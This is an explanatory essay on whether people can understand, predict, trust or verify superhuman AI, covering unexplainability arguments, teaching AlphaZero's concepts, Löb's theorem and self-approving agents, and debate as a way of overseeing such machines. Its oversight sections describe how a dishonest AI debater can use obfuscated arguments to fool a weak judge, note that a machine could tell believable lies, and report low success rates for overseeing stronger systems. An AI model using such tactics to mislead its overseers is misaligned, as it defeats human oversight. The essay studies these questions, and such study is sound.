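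Yampolskiy next compares explaining to compressing a file without losing information. A good explanation has to be shorter than the whole model, and no method can shorten every possible file. But this doesn't tell us whether the decisions of useful machines can be compressed. Compression is also a poor measure of understanding, since AlphaZero's weights compress into a short program and people still can't understand them.

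Another argument uses intelligence tests. Universities set higher entrance scores for harder subjects, and Yampolskiy infers that each concept requires some minimum intelligence. He predicts a barrier at an IQ of around 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. But an IQ score only ranks people against each other, so it doesn't measure an amount of intelligence that a concept could require. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in 10²³ would reach. He also compares people facing a superintelligence to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from. This comparison supports his argument less well than he intends, because the child will be able to understand the full answer in ten years.

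### Weaker automata and unprovable conjectures

Yampolskiy's more technical arguments draw on the theory of computation, which has precise results about what weak machines can't do and stronger ones can. For example, a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, can't check whether a string of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets.

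To see why, suppose the machine has k states and reads each string of zero to k opening brackets, starting afresh each time. There are k + 1 strings but only k states, so two of the strings must leave it in the same state. From then on, it will respond to both in the same way. If one string had three brackets and the other five, it will accept both or reject both when three closing brackets follow, and one of those results will be wrong. Adding a stack, a pile of symbols that can grow without limit, solves the problem.

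Yampolskiy suggests that people will fail to comprehend a superintelligence just as finite automata fail at harder tasks. But he concedes that people and superintelligent machines belong to the same class "given infinite time", so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Every physical computer has finite memory and is strictly speaking a finite automaton, as the superintelligence would be.

The remaining difference is practical, but it could still be enormous. Yampolskiy contrasts the roughly seven items that people can hold in short-term memory with a machine that holds a trillion. Pencil and paper help a person count brackets, but they might not help with an idea that only makes sense when thousands of facts are in view at once. People partly get round this limit by naming complicated things and reasoning with the names. A calculus student, for example, can use the word "derivative" without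 going back to its definition each time. Nobody knows how far this method can go, which seems to me the most important uncertainty in the argument.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem about unprovable truths. He maps an AI's decisions onto conjectures about whole numbers, and explanations onto proofs. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

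This argument fails because he admits that the mapping need not preserve the meaning of the decisions. Somebody could assign the decision to reject a mortgage to an unprovable conjecture or equally well to 2 + 2 = 4, and neither has anything to do with the mortgage. A mapping that did preserve meaning would use the statement that this program, given this application, answers "reject". If that statement is true, listing every step the program took always proves it. The proof might be far too long to read, but then the obstacle is length again. It may be much harder, or impossible, to prove that a decision was the best one possible, but the machine would have the same difficulty.

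### Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem that seems to bear directly on whether people could understand an artificial mind. Charlesworth first published the theorem in 2006 and explains it in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). It concerns halting problems, which involve determining whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever.

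Halting problems can be very hard. A program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds any. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that it never stops.

Let S be software that tries to solve halting problems, and let A be any agent, such as a person, a robot or a group of people with computers. Charlesworth proved that if A can correctly deduce certain facts about when S is right and wrong, A can prove that S fails on some halting problem that A can solve.

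The proof uses a program S′ that runs S on the question of whether S′ itself will stop, and then does the opposite of S's answer, running forever if the answer is that it stops and stopping if the answer is that it runs forever. Any answer S gives about S′ is therefore wrong. If S never gives an answer, S′ waits forever.

By assumption, A can prove which of these happens. If S gives a wrong answer, A knows that the opposite answer is right. If S gives no answer, A knows that S′ runs forever. In both cases A solves a problem that S can't. Charlesworth's argument allows A to make any number of mistakes about other programs, whereas earlier arguments of this sort assumed that people reason without error.

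The theorem also implies that if a machine can solve every halting problem that people can solve, then people can't deduce all the required facts about it. But the required facts are so demanding that failing to deduce them doesn't prove that people can't comprehend the machine. For every possible program, A must be able to prove whether S gives a wrong answer about it. Suppose S answers "it stops" every time, which a child could understand. S is wrong about exactly those programs that run forever, so A would have to solve every halting problem, which no computer can do.

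The theorem therefore rules out a complete set of proofs about certain machines, but it doesn't prevent anyone from knowing how a machine works or proving that it has a particular property, such as playing only legal chess moves. Charlesworth thinks the theorem on its own restricts only an agent's ability to understand itself by deduction. Even that requires an assumption he attributes to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that fully understanding something involves reasoning about a program that simulates it. People explain many of their decisions without a complete theory of their own brains, which is a reason to doubt Yampolskiy's inference that a system that can't comprehend itself can't explain itself.

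### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

These arguments leave open how much people can learn from a superhuman machine. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* by extracting chess ideas from AlphaZero and teaching them to four grandmasters.

The team looked for positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They assumed that AlphaZero preferred its line because of some concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's internal numbers. To find it, they solved this problem:

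minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the list of internal numbers at a step of the preferred line, and z⁻ is the list at the same step of a worse one. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. ‖v‖₁ sums the sizes of v's entries, and keeping it small yields a direction that involves few of the internal numbers. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids. To check the method, the team applied it to known human themes and pushed the network's internal numbers in the directions it found. The network then solved more puzzles on those themes, so the directions affected its play.

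The team then trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each candidate concept and kept only the concepts that this version couldn't already apply but could learn to apply to new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team also removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because positions from human games could account for them about as well as those from AlphaZero's games.

The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

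| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, going from a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, although the fourth gained only one puzzle. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, and the final puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have become better at guessing AlphaZero's style without grasping the particular concepts. But Schut and colleagues report that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

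The players' comments are in some ways more informative than the scores. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked an enemy pawn to advance, and then retreated it to the natural square. Human players know this trick, but here the pawn's advance also weakened the enemy king, which allowed a queen sacrifice a few moves later that didn't win immediately. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained why it worked. This player's score on puzzles for the same concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four on a new set.

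The attempt to teach another concept, which involved valuing space over material, failed. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but later rejected the right move because the opponent could keep extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples.

The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman machine's knowledge, including concepts they hadn't found in centuries of play. It can't show that they can learn all of it, because the team looked only for concepts with a simple form inside the network and kept only those that another network could learn quickly. The people taught were also among the best players in the world.

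### How far chess generalises

Chess may also limit how strange good play can be. The board has 64 squares, everyone can see every piece, and the rules never change. A superhuman player still has to develop pieces, protect a king and give checkmate, so a strong human can usually recognise some of what it is doing. Other fields have their own limits. To design a city well, a machine would have to produce streets and railways that residents could find their way around.

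Chess endgame databases contain forced wins that last for dozens of moves, and often nobody can explain a particular move except by saying that every alternative takes longer or fails. But these wins come from checking every possibility, so they don't show that a machine had an idea people can't grasp. Most problems in science and engineering have far too many possibilities to check this way. A machine that succeeds there has to exploit regularities, which people may be able to learn.

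But those regularities could be much messier than the ones in chess. Whether a drug slows ageing may depend on thousands of interacting molecules, and a machine might predict the result from all of them at once even if no small set of causes explains it. A lesson in biology is also much harder to test than one in chess, because a grandmaster can play out a line in minutes, while a trial of an ageing drug could take decades.

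A 16th-century gunsmith could probably have learned how a nuclear bomb works, given several years and good textbooks. He could never have predicted it, though, and he would have needed teachers who wanted him to understand. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced machine could instead tell believable lies, suited to what each listener can follow. In Schut's experiment, the team took ideas directly from AlphaZero's internal numbers and search, so they didn't have to rely on AlphaZero's explanations of its play.

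## Whether a machine can be trusted when its actions cannot be predicted

Grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas after it had chosen its moves. People deciding whether a superhuman machine should run a power grid need to judge it before it acts. They can't do that by checking its future actions one at a time if they can't predict them.

The novelist Vernor Vinge faced a version of this problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected the story: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found, builds on Vinge's account to make an argument about machines.

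### Vinge's argument

A weaker player cannot predict every move of a better one unaided, because anyone who could would play just as well. Deep Blue's designers, for example, could not predict all of its moves unaided.

Nobody can predict every move of a better player, but even a beginner can often predict a forced recapture. The argument applies only to games where skill lies entirely in choosing moves, since a coach may know where a tennis champion will hit the ball and still be unable to hit it there. The game must also be complicated enough that the weaker player doesn't already know the best play, because even a child who has mastered noughts and crosses can match any machine at it.

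The word "unaided" also matters. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. That would take centuries for each move, but a second copy of the machine could do most of the calculation in minutes. Running a copy is a good way to test a machine. But the testers have to know which situations to try, and a machine that acts in the outside world will meet some that nobody thought of.

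### Predicting the result without the moves

The result of a game is often much easier to predict than the moves. Chess organisations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A grandmaster is rated roughly 800 points above an ordinary club player. For that gap, 10^(−d/400) is 0.01, so the grandmaster's expected score E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A spectator who barely knows the rules can therefore expect the grandmaster to take about 99 points from 100 games without being able to predict the next move.

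Arbital's article illustrates the difference with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. If you know nothing about chess and give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%, RandomBlue plays completely at random and a beginner could beat it. You make the same forecast of the next move for both players, but you should expect very different results.

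If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, your prospects have probably got worse, because it scored that move above all the others, including the one you thought best. A similarly unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

This reasoning assumes that the machine works as its designers intended. If a bug did cause Deep Blue's strange move in the first game of the 1997 match, Kasparov was in effect playing RandomBlue for that move.

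### Knowing what the machine is aiming at

Suppose a programmer reversed a sign in Deep Blue so that it searched for the positions worst for itself. It would search just as fast and its moves would be just as hard to predict, but it would lose nearly every game. A spectator who knew only that the machine was very good at finding what it searched for couldn't say who would win. People need to know both what the machine is aiming for and how capable it is to be confident of the outcome.

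Deep Blue's designers knew its aim because they had written the function that scored its positions. People can also infer an aim from a machine's record. Arbital's article suggests that if one short description fits the consequences of everything a machine has done so far, those consequences may be its goal, and people can expect similar consequences in the future. But several aims can fit the same record. For example, a machine that always plays to win and one that plays to win except in world championships will have the same record until they enter a world championship.

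We can predict some things about a machine without knowing its aim. Arbital's example is a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could tell that it moves energy efficiently, and that its builders were probably very intelligent, without knowing what the energy is for. But a machine could use energy efficiently to run a hospital or to make weapons, so such predictions help little in deciding whether to trust it.

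### Machines that approve other machines

If machines one day design their own replacements, they too may have to judge whether to trust a machine whose actions they cannot predict. In January 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released *Vingean Reflection*, a technical report by Fallenstein and Soares. It discusses how an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, could reason reliably about its future versions, even if those are far more intelligent than it is. Vingean reflection means reasoning about such a system without being able to work out exactly what it will do.

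Vinge's argument implies that the first agent can't list its successor's actions and check each one. It has to establish a general claim from the successor's design, such as "for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe". Deep Blue's programmers reasoned similarly, though informally, when they concluded from how it searched that it would try to win.

To make the problem precise, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on formal proofs. In a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", they asked when such an agent could approve a successor built on the same principles, which could then approve its own successor, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 turned out to be an obstacle.

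### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes the usual axioms for whole numbers. Write □X for the statement that T proves X. T can express this statement because a proof is a string of symbols, which a number can encode. Löb's theorem, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, is

if T proves (□X → X), then T proves X

T can prove □X → X only for statements X that it can already prove. This is surprising, because □X → X means only that if T proves X, then X is true, and anyone who trusts T believes that about every X.

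The proof relies on three facts about T, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions:

- If T proves X, then T also proves □X, because T can carry out the mechanical check of the proof.
- T proves that if □(X → Y) and □X both hold, then so does □Y.
- T proves that if □X holds, then so does □□X.

It also uses Gödel's methods to construct a self-referential sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then X", or □S → X. Suppose T proves □X → X.

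1. If □S holds, then so does □□S, by the third condition. Since T proves that S is equivalent to □S → X, the second condition then gives □X. This whole argument works inside T, so T proves □S → □X.
2. Combining this with □X → X, T proves □S → X.
3. But □S → X is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
4. By the first condition, T therefore proves □S.
5. From □S and □S → X, T proves X.

### The Löbian obstacle

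Suppose an agent A takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. A is considering building a faster successor, B, which takes an action if and only if it finds such a proof. A treats building B as an action, so it first needs a proof in T that whatever B does will be safe.

From B's code, A can prove that if B takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe. To get from there to the conclusion that b really is safe, A needs

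□(b is safe) → (b is safe)

By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if it already proves that b is safe. A would need the same implication for every action B might take, and a theory that proved them all would also prove that every action is safe, including poisoning a reservoir. So if T doesn't prove that harmful actions are safe, A can't approve B in this way, even though B follows the same rule as A. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

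A could still check each of B's actions, but then it would have to find the proofs itself and would gain little from having a faster successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which is safer but makes it only an assistant that proves theorems, rather than an independent successor.

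Giving A a stronger theory solves only part of the problem. If the original theory is T₀, the stronger theory T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent using T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, but not one that uses T₁, because Löb's theorem also applies to T₁. To approve a successor that uses T₁, the agent would need T₂, which adds the assumption that whatever T₁ proves is true.

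An agent that starts with T₁₀ can therefore build a successor that uses T₉, which can build one that uses T₈, and so on until the sequence ends at T₀ after ten steps. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, although a self-improving machine is supposed to become more capable. For instance, T₁₀ proves that T₉ is consistent, which T₉ itself can't prove.

Starting with infinitely many levels doesn't help much. An agent whose theory combines all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any n, such as a billion. But it has to choose a particular n, and after that each successor must use a lower level than the one before, until none are left.

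### Repairs that keep to formal proof

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* reports two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. These constructions are an alternative to the countdown, but the agents need carefully designed theories.

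*Working through a small tiling result* describes a simpler repair, using a program that is either offered chocolate, which it should accept, or shown another program and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. The goal is for every successor in the chain to accept chocolate, however long the chain gets.

A program is good if it and every later successor will take the chocolate. The natural design is to accept only programs that T proves to be good, but a program built this way can't accept a copy of itself. To prove the copy good, T would have to prove that every program it proves good really is good. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every program is good, including one that refuses chocolate. T also proves that such a program isn't good, so T would be inconsistent.

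The repair redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves are good in this same sense. The program does both, so it meets the new definition almost trivially, and T can prove that it does. It can therefore accept a copy of itself.

People who believe that whatever T proves is true can then conclude that every successor in the line is good. The first program takes chocolate and accepts only a successor that T proves good, so that successor also takes chocolate, and the same reasoning applies to each one after it. But these people have to assume that T is reliable, because the program never proves it. The repair is also fragile. The program rejects a successor that requires only a proof that a proof of goodness exists, although such a successor would be safe if T is reliable.

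Other researchers have tried changing the logic. Standard logics of knowledge include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If such a logic also meets the Löb conditions and allows self-referential sentences, it can prove any statement. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics with this sort of problem, and proposes two replacements.

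Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length, so limiting a program's time doesn't exempt it from the theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version to analyze a program that cooperates with another program only if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. When two copies of the program meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular. But the theorem guarantees that both copies find a proof and cooperate if the length limit is generous enough.

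### Replacing proof with probability

People rarely demand proof before trusting someone, so a more natural repair is to let agents work with probabilities. The researcher Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a way for an agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which researchers call probabilistic reflection. Its central principle is

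if a < P(X) < b, then P(a < P(X) < b) = 1

In other words, the agent is certain of its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but never exactly.

The margin prevents paradoxes. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than ½". If the agent knew its probabilities exactly, it could not consistently assign one to G. If it assigned less than ½, it would know that G was true and should assign 1. If it assigned ½ or more, it would know that G was false and should assign 0. With a tiny margin of error, it can consistently assign exactly ½, because it can't tell whether its probability is just below ½.

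This shows that an agent can have almost perfect knowledge of its own beliefs without contradiction. But Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that no feasible computation follows the scheme.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has settled yet. For example, before anyone calculates the quintillionth decimal digit of π, a sensible probability that it is a 7 is about 10%. Computers can run the method, but far too slowly for it to be practical.

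The method treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and keeps adjusting the prices. It guarantees that no trader who follows an efficient program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. If the prices failed to reflect some pattern that an efficient program could detect, a trader could exploit it forever, so the prices must eventually account for all such patterns.

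One consequence is a kind of self-trust. Roughly speaking, if Pₙ(X) is the probability the method gives to X on day n, and m is a later day, then

Pₙ(X, given that Pₘ(X) = p) ≈ p

For example, if the method learned today that its probability for a conjecture would be 90% next year, it would assign about 90% now. It can therefore defer to a better-informed version of itself without predicting what that version will conclude, which is very close to what Vingean reflection requires.

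But the guarantee only holds in the long run. Early probabilities can be almost anything, and the guarantee includes no date by which they will be sensible. It also covers only beliefs, so an agent that trusts its successor's beliefs still needs a reason to think the successor will act well on them.

### Theorems about trust from 2025 and 2026

Demski and colleagues therefore define trust in terms of decisions. One agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A property of an agent tiles if the agent's earlier decisions trust its later ones, so the agent has no motive to remove the property.

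Many agents don't even trust themselves in this sense. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that would pay has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and under the standard decision theories it should refuse. An agent that follows these theories would therefore want to modify itself before the toss so that it would pay.

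Demski and colleagues study agents that use updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent pays the $10 anyway, so it has no need to modify itself. Their most realistic theorem concerns an agent that makes each decision separately. It knows that its later choice will follow from its decision rule, but it doesn't know what the choice will be. In outline, if the agent is considering a modification that would force it to take some action a later, then

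value of forcing a = value of taking a later ≤ value of the best later action ≤ expected value of whatever the agent will choose

The equality assumes that the agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it came to do it. The first inequality is true by definition. The second assumes that the agent is right to trust its own decision rule. Under these assumptions, forcing the choice gains nothing.

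Most of the difficulty is in that last assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Elo ratings show that people can know this on average, but the theorem requires it for each decision. The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single later response. The 2025 follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, is a bit more realistic. According to its author's *understanding trust project update*, it allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's later reasoning. The first paper considered only deliberate modifications whose effects were certain.

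*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the assumption by letting the agent misjudge its later choices. It proves that the agent can overrate a modification by no more than the sum of its errors, and that under certain conditions these errors average out to zero as the agent learns. The agent could still go on making mistakes forever. If it erred on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it would make only 20 mistakes in the first million rounds, and its average error would shrink towards zero. If one of those mistakes was a permanent change to its own goals, the agent might have no chance to learn from it.

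### From ideal provers to people

People may still be justified in trusting a machine more capable than they are. Löb's theorem restricts agents that accept only what their own theory proves, and people have never worked like that. A mathematician who thinks the theory T is reliable can approve an agent that relies on it. The obstacle appears when machines have to approve an endless series of further machines, each by proof. People could avoid it by approving every new machine themselves, for as long as they could judge the designs.

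In another respect, the ideal agents have a much easier job than people do. They can read their successor's code, which contains the rule that it acts only on proofs of safety, and they have an exact definition of "safe". They start out knowing what the successor is aiming at. People don't know this about a large trained network, and that is probably a bigger problem for judging real machines than Löb's theorem.

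People who cannot predict a machine's actions can still rely on its record, as they do with chess ratings. Ratings work because players play many similar games, everyone agrees on the results, and losing does little harm. A machine that runs a power grid may face situations unlike any in its record, and a single failure could be disastrous. Even a very good record may not be enough. If a machine has a 99% chance of getting each critical decision right, independently of the others, its chance of getting 100 in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

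One lesson of Löb's theorem does seem to carry over to people. If a theory proves that everything it proves is true, then it also proves that 0 = 1, so such a theory is worthless. A machine's assurance that its reasoning is sound is also weak evidence, but for a simpler reason: a machine with unsound reasoning could give the same assurance. Evidence for trusting the machine has to come from somewhere else.

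Abram Demski, the first author of *Understanding Trust*, is now working more directly on the human case. *Abram Demski*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a model in which one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second. This is harder to decide than when to trust a later version of oneself, because the two may not describe the world with the same concepts. Updateless decision theory also needs a prior, the probabilities an agent starts with before it has any evidence. *coherent care*, an essay from the same line of research, warns that assuming a prior seems problematic when people and machines may use different concepts.

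## What can be checked without being understood

People don't have to trust or understand a machine if they can check its answers, and checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. For example, finding the factors of 8051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 23 divisions, while checking that 8051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a mathematician, a superhuman machine or a lucky guess.

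### Finding and checking

A solver might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). This trick is quick only because the factors are close together, and nobody knows a quick method for factoring large numbers in general on ordinary computers. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over many machines. A laptop can check the result by multiplying the two factors, which takes a tiny fraction of a second.

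A factor is a witness, an object that can be checked to confirm that a claim is true. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a witness. Most experts believe that P is smaller than NP, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes much harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

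The gap between finding a solution and checking it may be narrower than once thought. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that the search time for one standard NP problem must grow exponentially. Even if the disproof holds up, finding a solution could still be far slower than checking one.

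*Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, recounts an exchange about what would happen if P equaled NP. A fast search could then find the smallest circuit for a job such as planning a salesman's route, but nobody would know why the circuit worked. The computer scientist Ryan Williams replied that the same search could find the shortest proof that the circuit does its job. People might not understand the proof, but they could run it through a proof checker.

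### Interactive proofs

Some true claims have no known short witness. If a machine claims that a puzzle has exactly 5,000 solutions, it can list them, but the list doesn't show that there are no others. A judge may still be able to check such a claim through an interactive proof, in which a judge with little computing power questions a prover who has unlimited computing power but may be lying. The judge picks some of the questions at random.

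Take the formula f(x, y) = x + y + xy. The prover claims that the four results of setting x and y to 0 or 1 add up to 5. The judge could easily add four numbers, but a formula with 100 variables would have 2¹⁰⁰ results to add. The following method needs only one round per variable.

1. The prover sends a formula for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), which is g(x) = 3x + 1. The judge checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 4 = 5.
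2. The judge picks a random value for x, say 7, and works out g(7) = 22. The claim is now that f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 22, which has one variable fewer.
3. The prover sends a formula for f(7, y), which is h(y) = 8y + 7. The judge checks that h(0) + h(1) = 7 + 15 = 22.
4. The judge picks a random value for y, say 4, and checks h(4) = 39 against the original formula: 7 + 4 + 28 = 39.

A prover who claimed a total of 6 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 4x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula matches the true one for at most one value of x. If the judge picks from a million values, the lie almost certainly leads to another false claim in the next round, and the judge catches it at the end.

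Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method around 1990. Adi Shamir soon extended it to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, along with many questions about which player wins a game if both play perfectly, for games on boards of any size with a reasonable limit on the number of moves.

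### Two debaters and a weak judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two machines could argue in front of a human judge. They hoped each machine would expose the other's mistakes, including ones the judge would not have found alone.

Suppose the judge has a list of 1,024 numbers but only has time to look at one. Debater A says the numbers add up to 51,300, and debater B disagrees. A must give separate sums for the first 512 numbers and the last 512, and the judge checks that the two sums add up to 51,300. If A's total is wrong, at least one of the two sums is wrong, and B picks a wrong one to dispute. A splits that half in the same way, and so on. After ten halvings, the debaters are arguing about a single number, which the judge looks up.

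If A's total is right, A can give correct sums at every stage and win whichever half B disputes. So the honest debater always wins, and the judge does ten additions instead of 1,023. For a billion numbers, 30 halvings would be enough.

The same method works on computations. A computer with s bits of memory has at most 2ˢ possible states, so if it hasn't finished after 2ˢ steps, it is stuck in a loop. Suppose A claims a computation ends in "yes". A writes down the state of the memory at the halfway point, and B chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after s halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. A judge who works in polynomial time can therefore settle any problem in PSPACE with the help of two ideal debaters, even though the computation might take longer than the age of the universe.

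"Ideal" is a very strong assumption, because to win honestly a debater must know the state of the memory halfway through a computation that may be far too long for any machine to run.

### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can make a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, without knowing where the flaw is. An honest debater with limited computing power may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the flaw either. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this an obfuscated argument in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions.

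For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime and offers to defend this by halving the range of possible factors. The honest debater can run a fast test which shows that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, so the honest debater has to guess which part of the range to dispute. The debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will side with the dishonest debater. The judge could run the fast test too, but many questions have no such test.

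The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every long argument that the other side distrusts, because some long arguments are correct.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different kind of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One machine, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, without having to find a flaw. The prover can then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

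Suppose a false argument has 100 essential steps, and the estimator gives each a 98% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the estimator can reject the conclusion without identifying the wrong step. To win, the prover would have to show that the estimates are badly wrong, which is hard for a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is either.

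A correct argument with 100 essential steps can fail in the same way, because an estimate of 98% for each step is nearly right and the prover gains little by challenging it. The guarantee therefore assumes that true answers have "stable" arguments, whose conclusions barely change when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. A case built on several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a long chain of essential steps isn't. The guarantee also assumes that the judge can answer the smallest questions reliably and that the machines play the game well, though training might not teach them to.

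### Experiments with weak judges

Several teams have tested debate on reading comprehension, where the debaters can see a story and the judge can't. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a "consultancy", where a single expert argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they answered without help.

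Hiding a story from the judge means the judge knows less than the debaters, but people overseeing a superhuman machine would also be less able than the machine. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge strong ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the judge lacked information and gave mixed results otherwise.

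Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated that oversight of a system 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer would succeed 52% of the time in debate, 14% in the hidden-identity game Mafia, 10% in finding planted flaws in code and 9% in a war game. The experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about judges facing a general superhuman machine. They suggest that debate is one of the better methods but could still fail about half the time.

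### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

Mathematics should be the easiest place to use machines that people don't understand, because formal proofs are witnesses that a proof checker can test. OpenAI provided a large real example on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) notes that the repository listed 719 manuscripts by 9 October.

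OpenAI had withdrawn the other three. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. The company revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

About 42% of the manuscripts' main results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker, according to repository figures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the other results could contain errors. In August, it had published its Astra model's solutions to ten old problems, all with complete Lean proofs, as Quartz (2026) reported.

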